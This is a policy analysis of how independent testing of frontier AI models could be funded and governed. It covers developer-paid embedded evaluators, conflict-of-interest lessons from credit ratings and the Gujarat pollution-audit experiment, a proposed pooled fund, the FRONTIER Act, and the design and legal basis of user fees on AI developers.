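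Tax funding costs each taxpayer little. Even IFP's $84 million would come to about 25 cents per US resident a year, and IFP compares the total to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Whether it is fair to charge taxpayers is therefore mostly a matter of principle. A more practical weakness is that CAISI's funding depends on annual decisions by politicians who have other uses for the money and their own views about individual developers.

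## What happens when developers pay private evaluators directly?

Developers that hire their own evaluators can start within weeks and show them far more than outside testers usually see. The drawback is that the developer chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next time. Nobody has measured how often this distorts findings about AI models. The closest evidence comes from India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported false readings. The auditors reported much more accurately once factories no longer controlled the auditors' hiring and pay.

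### Who evaluates frontier models now

METR kept to its policy of taking no payment from AI companies when Anthropic invited it in. In September 2026 the two were discussing a role that METR would fund itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Funding itself means METR has no fee to lose, but critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence. Sacks points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

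Many evaluators have a more direct financial link to developers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an outside evaluation usually happens when the developer either agrees to give an outside group access or commissions the work and pays for it. The developer controls the terms in both cases.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would offer similar access.

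Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's staff will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic will also bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

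Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet.

Accenture is also a major customer and sales partner of Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025).

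On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture clearly has other significant business with AI companies, but nothing in the announced terms suggests that it fails the other two conditions.

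A developer's fees could influence even a firm as large as Accenture, because a client that provides little of a firm's revenue can still matter a great deal to the team that serves it. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Enron's fees were also less than 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts.

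### Who controls access and publication

METR's staff had started work inside Anthropic by 15 October. Boero (2026) reported that six of them had access comparable to an employee's, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

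Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which also determine what an evaluator may publish.

| Level | What the evaluator does | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | Works with more information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Works with employee-like access | Similar to level 2 | METR |

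Evaluators at the two higher levels can publicly challenge a redaction. METR, for example, can say it disagrees with one as long as it does not reveal the hidden information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices.

These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The concern is real, since details that explain a model's risks can also help a competitor build its own.

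METR takes no fee and has the strongest access and publication rights of any Anthropic evaluator. Anthropic said its other partnerships, including one with Accenture, were at an early stage and had more limited rights. An evaluator with its own money may be able to negotiate stronger rights because it can refuse the work. The difference may also reflect experience, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

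Access can work as a reward even when no money changes hands. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its work. But any evaluator in that position knows that the company it is criticising will decide whether to expand its access.

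Embedded evaluators should at least have more time. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, whereas evaluators already inside a company can begin while it is still training a model. But no agreed standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the Accenture deal.

### What direct payment does well

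Private contracts are fast. METR's staff were inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's essay, while CAISI was still waiting for Congress to decide on its 2027 budget. A law would take longer. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators, and developers would not have to hire one until a year after the department licensed the first. If the department used all 180 days, the requirement would begin about a year and a half after the bill became law.

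Developers also have more money than government testers. Anthropic's expected $1 billion investment averages $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's current appropriation. The comparison is rough because the investment is meant to build evaluation capacity in general and Anthropic can change its plans.

Access to the developer may matter more than the money. A government tester usually receives a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who built it. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. A legislature could order the same access, but employees may speak more freely to an evaluator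 their company has invited.

Private evaluators can also recruit skilled staff more easily, because they aren't bound by the federal pay scale that makes it hard for CAISI to hire. They are harder for politicians to silence too, since the administration that stopped CAISI's publications has no comparable authority over METR.

Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues for competition among private overseers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too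 slowly, partly because developers change their models almost every week.

Evaluators compete to satisfy whoever chooses them. If an insurer or a government chose, they would compete to be accurate. A developer also wants accuracy, because hidden flaws are costly, but it wants a cheap, quick and favourable report too. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it.

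### Why the client's choice matters

Honest evaluators can differ in how strict they are. If a developer prefers milder ones, those it hires will be milder on average than the field as a whole. Evaluators will notice who gets hired, and those who want the developer's next contract will have a reason to describe a doubtful result generously, shorten the list of problems or leave an awkward question out of the evaluation.

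A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to write mild reports can be. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million in profit a year from one developer, which has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year if the reports are mild and a 70% chance if they are strict. The evaluator's expected total profit is $2 million divided by the yearly chance of losing the client, or $20 million for mild reports and about $6.7 million for strict ones, a difference of about $13.3 million.

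The evaluator must weigh that gain against the risk of exposure. If there is a 5% chance that someone will show its mild reports to be wrong, strict reporting is more profitable only if exposure would cost it more than about $267 million. A rule against paying by result does not change this calculation, because it fixes only the fee for the current report, and the developer still decides on the next contract.

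Credit ratings are the best-known example of the problem with companies paying their own evaluators. The large agencies sold ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while only Moody's charged the issuers. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

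Before 2008, a bank that could not get the top AAA rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could take it to another. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings were too high partly because banks paid the agencies, and partly because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

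### The experiment in Gujarat

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed how auditors were hired and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditor's report went to the regulator.

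The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. The other half kept the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
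- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings at the same factories soon afterwards, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. Independent back-checks put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

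Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was breaking the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more accurately for the factories in the new one, so differences in honesty or skill between firms could not explain that gap.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but clear reduction relative to the variation between factories. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for extreme cases. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit scheme.

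The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Random assignment may have had the largest effect, or auditors may have feared the back-checks and cared little about who paid them. A government that copied only the central pool might not get the same result.

AI evaluators may not misreport as often as auditors did in Gujarat. Those auditors worked for hundreds of little-known factories and had little public reputation to protect, while a few prominent organisations evaluate frontier models and other researchers read their reports closely. The experiment gives stronger evidence that direct payment encourages misreporting than about how much.

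### What the law requires of paid evaluators

The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of private review. In one, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the audit's results.

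Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the framework itself was good enough. This assessment has more influence on safety, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The section on IVOs does not repeat the ban on making payment depend on the result, but the department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could include such a ban in them.

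The developer would still choose its own licensed IVO, and the bill sets no minimum contract term, so a developer that disliked its IVO could look for another. The bill's only fee, for the register of developers, would not pay for any of this work.

Several provisions would make leniency riskier. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see it first and press for changes. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months, and would have to disclose any limits on its access. The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like a back-check. The government would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

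Another provision would work against these by making a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This could encourage good evaluators to enter a risky business, but it would also remove much of the financial risk of being careless, leaving loss of the licence as the main threat.

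It is also unclear whether Accenture could qualify. An IVO must demonstrate independence from the AI industry, but the bill leaves the details to regulations. The rule for compliance auditors refers to a "financial interest" without defining it, so the phrase could mean only shares in the other company or also cover a large sales partnership. The researchers' letter proposes ruling out other significant business, which would settle the matter. US law already restricts what else a company's financial auditor may sell it.

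Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, but the law names no agency to approve them. The independence rule may be hard to apply to an auditor that earns most of its income from developers' fees.

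Other states rely on voluntary schemes. California's SB 813, which passed in September, lets the state designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. This gives companies a legal reason to look for an evaluator that is likely to pass them.

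### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping private evaluators but ending developers' control over them. A law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the amount and complexity of the evaluation work they create. Developers would owe the money whatever the evaluators found. As the system grew, companies that use AI products would also contribute.

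One body would decide which evaluators qualify and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed within that body but governed independently, would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A public body would approve its budget, as the SEC does for the US audit board.

An evaluator would bid for an assignment by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the access it needs. A committee would first reject bids that were technically weak or insecure, then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could choose between them competitively or in rotation. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or missing skills, but could not pick its own. Evaluators would receive payment at agreed stages, such as when they deliver the evidence, with no bonus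 for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies that paid in nor the original evaluator could block this work.

Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, and evaluators would benefit from steady funding. That is a reason to examine the details, but the proposal draws on existing institutions. One is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, and keeps the committees that review its research separate from its sponsors.

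A voluntary pool offers less protection. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta can't remove a board member unless independent trustees agree. But the trust periodically needs new money from Meta, so the board still depends on the company's willingness to keep funding it.

The table compares the proposal with the Gujarat experiment and the two versions of direct payment.

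| | Gujarat experiment | Pooled fund | FRONTIER Act IVO | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | The fund's committee | The developer, from a licensed list | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Central pool | Compulsory fund | The developer | Anthropic |
| How the price is set | Fixed fee | Bids that meet a quality standard | Contract | Contract |
| Who checks the work | Independent technicians | The oversight body, with a reserve for repeat tests | The Commerce Department | No agreed system yet |

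The pooled fund shares the experiment's most direct limits on the client's influence, because developers would neither choose nor pay the evaluator. It also provides for repeat tests. But a committee would choose evaluators instead of assigning them at random, so the fund's independence would depend on who appointed the committee. Evaluators would have a reason to please the administrator instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the administrator wants accurate reports.

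Random assignment may not be practical for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and competing audit firms, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. If only two organisations could assess a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a random draw would give a developer the same evaluator twice in a row half the time. Random assignment also can't remove the friendships and assumptions that people share in such a small field.

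Back-checks would also be harder for AI models. Two technicians who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong. When two teams test the same model, the second may find a dangerous ability because it wrote better prompts or spent more time, so a disagreement would not prove that the first team was lenient. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as Gujarat did in the second year, could therefore punish honest work. Back-checks would be more reliable for simpler matters, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it promised and reported all the results.

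Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the worst offenders. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators' findings would be evidence for regulators and courts to act on, so the fund itself could not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Several bodies in the plan, including the fund administrator, do not exist yet. Until a legislature creates them, developers will keep choosing and paying most of their evaluators.

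## How would a fee for model testing have to be designed?

A fee for model testing would work best as a yearly charge on the largest developers, with taxes paying part of the cost and Congress setting the total without negotiating it with the companies that pay it. Drug fees are a poor template because they rely on companies wanting a well-staffed regulator. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until FDA approves it, so it gains when its fees pay for more reviewers. An AI developer has much less to gain if it can release a model before the government finishes testing it, and it might prefer an understaffed tester.

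### How model testing differs from drug review

| | Drug review | Model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Makers of about 2,800 products, plus applicants | About five developers |
| Who runs the tests | The company, and FDA examines the results | The government, on a model the developer supplies |
| Time for a first review | Six or ten months | Days or weeks |
| If the government objects | The company can't sell the drug | The developer can still release the model |

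When one drug leaves the market, FDA's fees on the others barely change. If one of the 2,815 products it expected to charge in fiscal year 2026 had dropped out, the fee on each of the others would have risen by about $157. If a model tester split a fixed total equally among five developers and one left, each of the others would owe 25 percent more.

The small number of developers makes it practical for the government to do the testing itself. Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal AI law. She notes that governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. With about five frontier developers, she thinks government staff could start sooner and would be more independent than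 assessors whom the developers pay.

Testing also costs money before any model arrives, because the tester has to write its own tests, hire people who can run them and set up secure computers. Khan expects scarce experts and classified facilities to cost more than ordinary computing, because running a trained model takes far less computing than training one. Testing one more model therefore costs less than the average per model.

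Developers also release models much faster than companies submit drugs, and they keep changing them afterwards. A law would have to define which changes count as a new model. In its proposal, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for repeat tests but doesn't suggest any.

### What a missed deadline should trigger

OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June 2026, would require developers to submit the most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and their own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

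Khan argues that this makes a mandatory test "closer to" advisory. Without power to stop a release, CAISI would act as a well-funded team of government hackers whose findings the developer has to disclose. Disclosure and later lawsuits may be enough for most harms, but she points out that neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline also lets models go untested when CAISI is busiest.

Suppose CAISI can run three tests at once and each takes four weeks. Five developers submit models in the same week, and the deadline is 30 days. CAISI finishes three tests on time, and the other two models go on sale untested. This could happen without any coordination, since developers often release models in response to each other.

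If developers negotiated the fee, as drug companies do, they would have a reason to keep it low, because under OpenAI's design a shortage of testers would free them from the test. Drug companies, by contrast, wait longer for approval when FDA has too few reviewers. This is the strongest argument for keeping developers out of any negotiation over the total amount raised.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, a single 30-day extension would let CAISI finish the other two tests by day 56. A month is a long delay for developers whose competitors release models weeks apart. She also sees value in OpenAI's approach, which avoids putting one government censor between a company and the public.

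Giving the tester power to block a release would change developers' incentives. Anthropic proposed such a power eight days after OpenAI's document, in a framework modelled on aviation safety in which the government could stop or reverse a release that failed its tests. Developers would want more testers, because each delay would cost them sales. They would also want deadlines. The FDA's approvals clustered just before its own deadlines.

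Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a narrower power in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This avoids requiring a general licence, but it works only if the tester has found the danger in time.

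Developers and the tester can both abuse a testing deadline. A developer could submit a model with missing documents or poor access and let the time run out, so the clock should start only when the submission is complete and stop when access fails. The tester could routinely extend the deadline for every model, so Congress could allow one extension per model and require the tester to publish how often it uses them.

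Ball and Frazier, who favour voluntary tests, suggest a testing window of two or three weeks before release. That is shorter than the 20 business days that AEF-1 says an evaluation often needs.

The fee should not depend on whether the tester meets its deadline. A tester that had to refund a developer for a late report would have a financial reason to finish a weak report on time.

### Charging by the model or by the year

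A per-model fee seems fair because the developers that use the tester most would pay most, but the number of models is hard to predict. If a tester needed $120 million from fees and expected 15 models, it would charge $8 million for each. If developers submitted only 10, it would fall $40 million short and still have almost the same staff to pay. The FDA reduces this problem by averaging its applications over several years, but frontier models have only a short record to average.

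Developers could also avoid a per-model fee by calling a new model an update or by submitting several models as one system. If the fee were charged at public release, a developer could avoid it by using a model only inside the company. ARI would apply its rules to internal use as well, because a model may become dangerous before the public can use it.

A fee change can also affect when people apply. Lietzan describes how the US immigration service reviewed its fees in 2007 for the first time in nine years and raised them by an average of 86%. Applications surged in the month before the increase. Developers might likewise rush to submit models before a fee increase, and the resulting queue would be especially harmful if developers could release their models whenever the testing agency missed a deadline.

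A per-model fee would also discourage useful tests. A developer that fixed a flaw might not want to pay again to check whether the fix worked.

A yearly fee avoids most of these problems because developers would owe it whether or not they released anything. But it would encourage them to request too many tests, since each extra one would cost them nothing. A company could submit minor versions to get free advice, or to keep the tester too busy to examine a more important model closely. The tester would therefore need the right to choose which models to examine. It could also charge for extra tests that developers request, but those charges should be a small part of its income.

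### Dividing the cost among developers

A yearly charge needs a formula, but New York's law requires only "pro rata shares" and doesn't specify what they are based on. The obvious measures are revenue, computing power and the number of models.

Revenue is the easiest basis for a fee to check because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities. Deciding which revenue counts is harder. A company that includes its model in an office or cloud subscription could assign most of the price to the other software. Counting the whole group's revenue prevents this, but it also charges the group for sales of advertising or phones.

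A fee based on computing power would track risk more closely, since the most capable models usually take the most computing to train. But developers often keep secret how much they use, and they could lower their fee by training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. ARI calls computing power an imperfect proxy for capability because better methods let developers match today's models with less of it. It would use a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million of training spending in the past year, review the computing threshold regularly, and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

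The number of models is a poor basis for the yearly charge because it brings back the incentive to relabel them.

In this example of a fee based partly on revenue, a testing programme costs $150 million a year, near the top of the range that the Federation of American Scientists gave for a larger CAISI. Taxes cover $30 million, and five developers pay the other $120 million. Each developer pays a flat $8 million, which raises $40 million, and they split the remaining $80 million in proportion to revenue. The largest developer has $60 billion of the group's $140 billion in revenue, so it pays $8 million plus 60/140 of $80 million, or about $42.3 million.

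The table compares this formula with equal shares and with a charge based only on revenue. Bills are in millions of dollars.

| Revenue | Equal shares | Flat fee plus revenue share | Revenue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 24.0 | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| $50 billion | 24.0 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| $20 billion | 24.0 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| $8 billion | 24.0 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| $2 billion | 24.0 | 9.1 | 1.7 |

If developers pay equal shares, the tester depends least on any one company, because each supplies 16% of the budget. But the smallest developer then pays 1.2% of its revenue and the largest 0.04%. A fee based only on revenue takes 0.09% of every developer's revenue, and the largest then supplies 34% of the budget. Under the mixed formula, the largest supplies 28% of the budget, and the smallest still pays more than six times as high a percentage of its revenue as the largest.

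A revenue-based fee also depends on which businesses count as part of the company. Suppose the third developer, with $20 billion of revenue from AI, belongs to a group with $400 billion of total revenue. If the law counts the whole group's revenue, that developer's bill rises from $19.4 million to $69.5 million and the largest AI company's falls from $42.3 million to $17.2 million. Companies would fight hard over this definition. It should be in the statute or a formal regulation, since an EU court annulled fees on online platforms because the Commission had put its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act.

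### When a large payer leaves

A developer might stop paying because it stops developing frontier models, drops below the threshold or challenges the fee in court. If the largest developer in the example left and the programme's costs stayed the same, the other four would still have to pay $120 million. The second-largest developer's bill would rise 72%, from $36.6 million to $63 million, even though its own models had not changed. If the tester did not charge the other developers for the missing $42.3 million, it would lose 28% of its budget.

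A developer that pays the fee could put pressure on legislators without leaving the frontier, by telling them that a harsh test report might make it stop developing frontier models. Its competitors would have a reason to support it, because they would have to pay its share of the fee if it left.

One protection is a cap on the share of the budget that any one developer supplies. ARI would set such a cap for private verifiers, and the same could apply to a government tester. With a cap of 20%, neither of the two largest developers in the example would pay more than $30 million, and taxes would have to cover the $18.9 million that their fees would otherwise have raised above the cap. Taxpayers would then pay about a third of the programme's budget instead of a fifth, and losing one developer would cost the tester no more than 20% of its budget.

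A reserve would give the tester time to adjust if a developer left. The largest developer pays $42.3 million, which equals almost 15 weeks of the tester's spending, so FDA's minimum reserve of ten weeks would not replace that fee for a full year. Congress could also base each bill on the previous year's activity, so that a developer would owe one more payment after that activity ended.

Collecting from a company that refuses to pay is harder, because withholding the test would harm the public. Lietzan describes a better method. US customs requires airlines to post a bond and can claim twice the passenger fees they fail to hand over. A developer could similarly post a bond when it starts training a model above the threshold.

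### How much should come from taxes

Some tax funding alongside the fees would pay for work that developers have little reason to fund, such as studying foreign models for US intelligence agencies. It would also let the tester keep its core staff during a dispute over fees. But Congress could cut the tax funding once fees started to arrive, which is why the drug fee law requires a minimum level of it.

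The penalty for missing that minimum needs care. Suppose Congress cuts the $30 million in the example to $15 million:

| Rule | Fees collected | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum, and fees fill the gap | $135 million | $150 million |
| At most $4 of fees for every $1 of tax money | $60 million | $75 million |
| No fees unless taxes supply $30 million | $0 | $15 million |

Without a minimum appropriation, developers would pay 90% of the budget. An all-or-nothing rule would prevent that, but it would let a hostile Congress shut down most testing by cutting $15 million. An administration could do the same by leaving some of the appropriation unspent if the rule were based on spending, as one of FDA's conditions is. The matching rule is less drastic, but a $15 million cut would still lead to a loss of $75 million.

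A better rule would freeze the fees at their previous level when tax money fell short. The budget in the example would then fall by only the $15 million that Congress cut. Developers would not have to replace the money, and neither Congress nor the White House could use a small cut to stop the rest of the funding. But Congress would face no penalty for withdrawing its share, so developers might want the freeze to last only a few years.

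A spending minimum can also squeeze an agency's other programmes, as happened at FDA. Lietzan attributes this partly to drafters who did not expect later Congresses to add duties without enough money to carry them out. CAISI is inside NIST, so a rule that counted NIST's general spending could protect model testing by taking money from NIST's other laboratories. Giving CAISI its own budget line would make such a shift harder to hide.

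### Who decides what to test

Developers that pay for the tests will want to influence what is tested. The law can limit this by specifying the main risks to test for. ARI would write five into statute: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattack; AI that automates AI research; large-scale manipulation; and models that escape control or pursue the wrong aims. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove any.

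Control over the list matters less if developers control how the tester measures each risk. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of AI's ability to improve itself, and to use some of the developers' own data. Khan thinks some industry input is unavoidable because most of the experts work in industry. But she warns that a government test based on the industry's methods would give official approval to what the industry prefers. She wants the methods published and independently checked, and the public body to decide the final wording. Secrecy rules would prevent full publication of weapons tests, so outside scientists with security clearance would have to check those.

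Fees can pay for work that the payers dislike if the statute is broad enough. FDA's tobacco centre is funded entirely by fees from tobacco companies, and the law lets it spend them on anything related to regulating tobacco. According to Lietzan, it has used the money for a campaign encouraging smokers to quit. A similarly broad clause would let a model tester use fees to publish unwelcome findings or study Chinese models. A list of permitted uses as narrow as the one in the original drug user-fee law could rule out such work.

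Developers could still comment on costs. The US Patent and Trademark Office holds a public hearing on its fee plans, with an advisory committee, before it publishes a formal proposal for comment. Lietzan notes that the office can make larger changes at that early stage. An agency that tests models could use the same process to let developers challenge wasteful spending, without privately negotiating fees in exchange for promises about how the tests will work.

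### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

A flat fee is hardest on a developer that has just become large enough to owe it. A company at ARI's threshold of $100 million in annual training spending would owe $8 million, or 8% of its training budget, before adding its revenue share. It might stop training just below 10^26 operations or divide its spending between affiliates to avoid the charge.

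In the worked example, waiving the flat fee for the $2 billion developer would cut its bill from $9.1 million to about $1.3 million, and the largest developer would pay about $3.4 million more. Raising the fee gradually over several years would reduce the jump at the threshold. The law would also have to count affiliates' spending together. Companies that get a discount should still have their models tested, because a small developer can build a dangerous model.

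Fee payers may also object to paying for work that benefits possible competitors. When companies planned small nuclear reactors, they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the normal annual fee would make them uneconomic. Lietzan reports that the commission designed a different fee structure, but existing licence holders paid for the work because nobody had built such a reactor yet. Taxes would be a better way to fund the preparation of tests for new kinds of AI, since no developer would yet be paying fees on them.

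Foreign developers could be required to pay the fee as a condition of selling in the United States. But a foreign laboratory can publish a model on the internet and earn nothing from American customers, and an American cloud company might then offer the model for sale. Charging the cloud company would raise some money, but it would not give the tester access to the laboratory before release. The tester could still use tax money to examine the published model.

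Automatic release after a missed testing deadline is riskier for a model with open weights than for one that the company runs on its own computers. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and publishing them lets anyone run and modify the model. Khan points out that the developer can then no longer see what people do with it. The developer also can't recall the copies. The government could require developers to wait for the test result before publishing weights, even if it let other models go ahead after the deadline.

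The government's voluntary framework reportedly exempts open models. The exemption spares their developers the delay, but it also means that some models get no government test before release, after which nobody can withdraw them.

A revenue-based fee would charge open developers little if they gave their models away, unless it counted the revenue of the whole corporate group. Counting group revenue would bring in Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, but not a nonprofit with wealthy donors. Such a nonprofit would mostly pay the flat part of the fee, so a company could try to avoid the revenue-based part by funding a separate nonprofit to train its model. To prevent this, the law would have to treat whoever paid for the training as the developer.

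### What US law already allows

Congress would have to pass a law to create this kind of fee. Under two 1974 Supreme Court rulings, the 1952 statute that lets agencies charge for their services doesn't permit a general assessment on an industry.

In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, cable companies challenged a yearly charge of 30 cents per subscriber. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set the charge by taking the cost of regulating the industry, subtracting other fees and dividing the rest by the number of subscribers. The Court held that the 1952 statute let the FCC charge only for the value each company received, not for benefits to the public.

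The Federal Power Commission once divided its costs among electricity companies in proportion to their wholesale sales. In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, the Supreme Court rejected the charge because some of those companies had no business before the agency that year. The revenue share in the worked example has the same structure, so the Commerce Department could not impose it under the 1952 statute.

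Lower courts have given agencies more room to charge for particular services. According to Lietzan, an agency may recover the full cost of a service to an identifiable company even if the public also benefits incidentally, but not the cost of work that serves a separate public interest. The Commerce Department might therefore be able to charge for a test that a developer requested, if it first issued regulations, but it would have trouble charging for general research into better tests. A federal appeals court also ruled in 1976 that agencies can't charge a company much more for the same service because its income is higher, or give a company a discount just because it is small.

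None of this restricts a new statute in the same way. In 1989, in a case about pipeline safety fees, the Supreme Court said that Congress can let an agency recover costs that don't directly benefit the payers if it clearly indicates that intention, whether the charge is a fee or a tax. In 2025 the Court upheld the revenue-based charge that telephone companies pay to support service in poor and rural areas.

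The law would have to state clearly that the government can charge developers for testing. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The case arose after the government made herring boats pay for onboard monitors under a law that did not plainly allow it. An agency that relied on a vague clause to charge developers would face the same challenge, and courts would not defer to its interpretation.

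The difference between a fee and a tax still matters in a few ways. *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* (Saturno, 2022) separates money that Congress raises through its power to tax from money that people pay in voluntary or business dealings with the government. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that this does not cover a law that creates a particular programme and raises money to support it. Starting the bill in the House and limiting the fee to the cost of testing would avoid most of the argument over whether the charge is a tax.

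The Constitution also bans taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exported cargo because the charge depended on the cargo's value and not on the services the exporter used. A fee based on worldwide revenue could face a similar challenge, although the ban refers to "articles" and may not cover AI services sold online.

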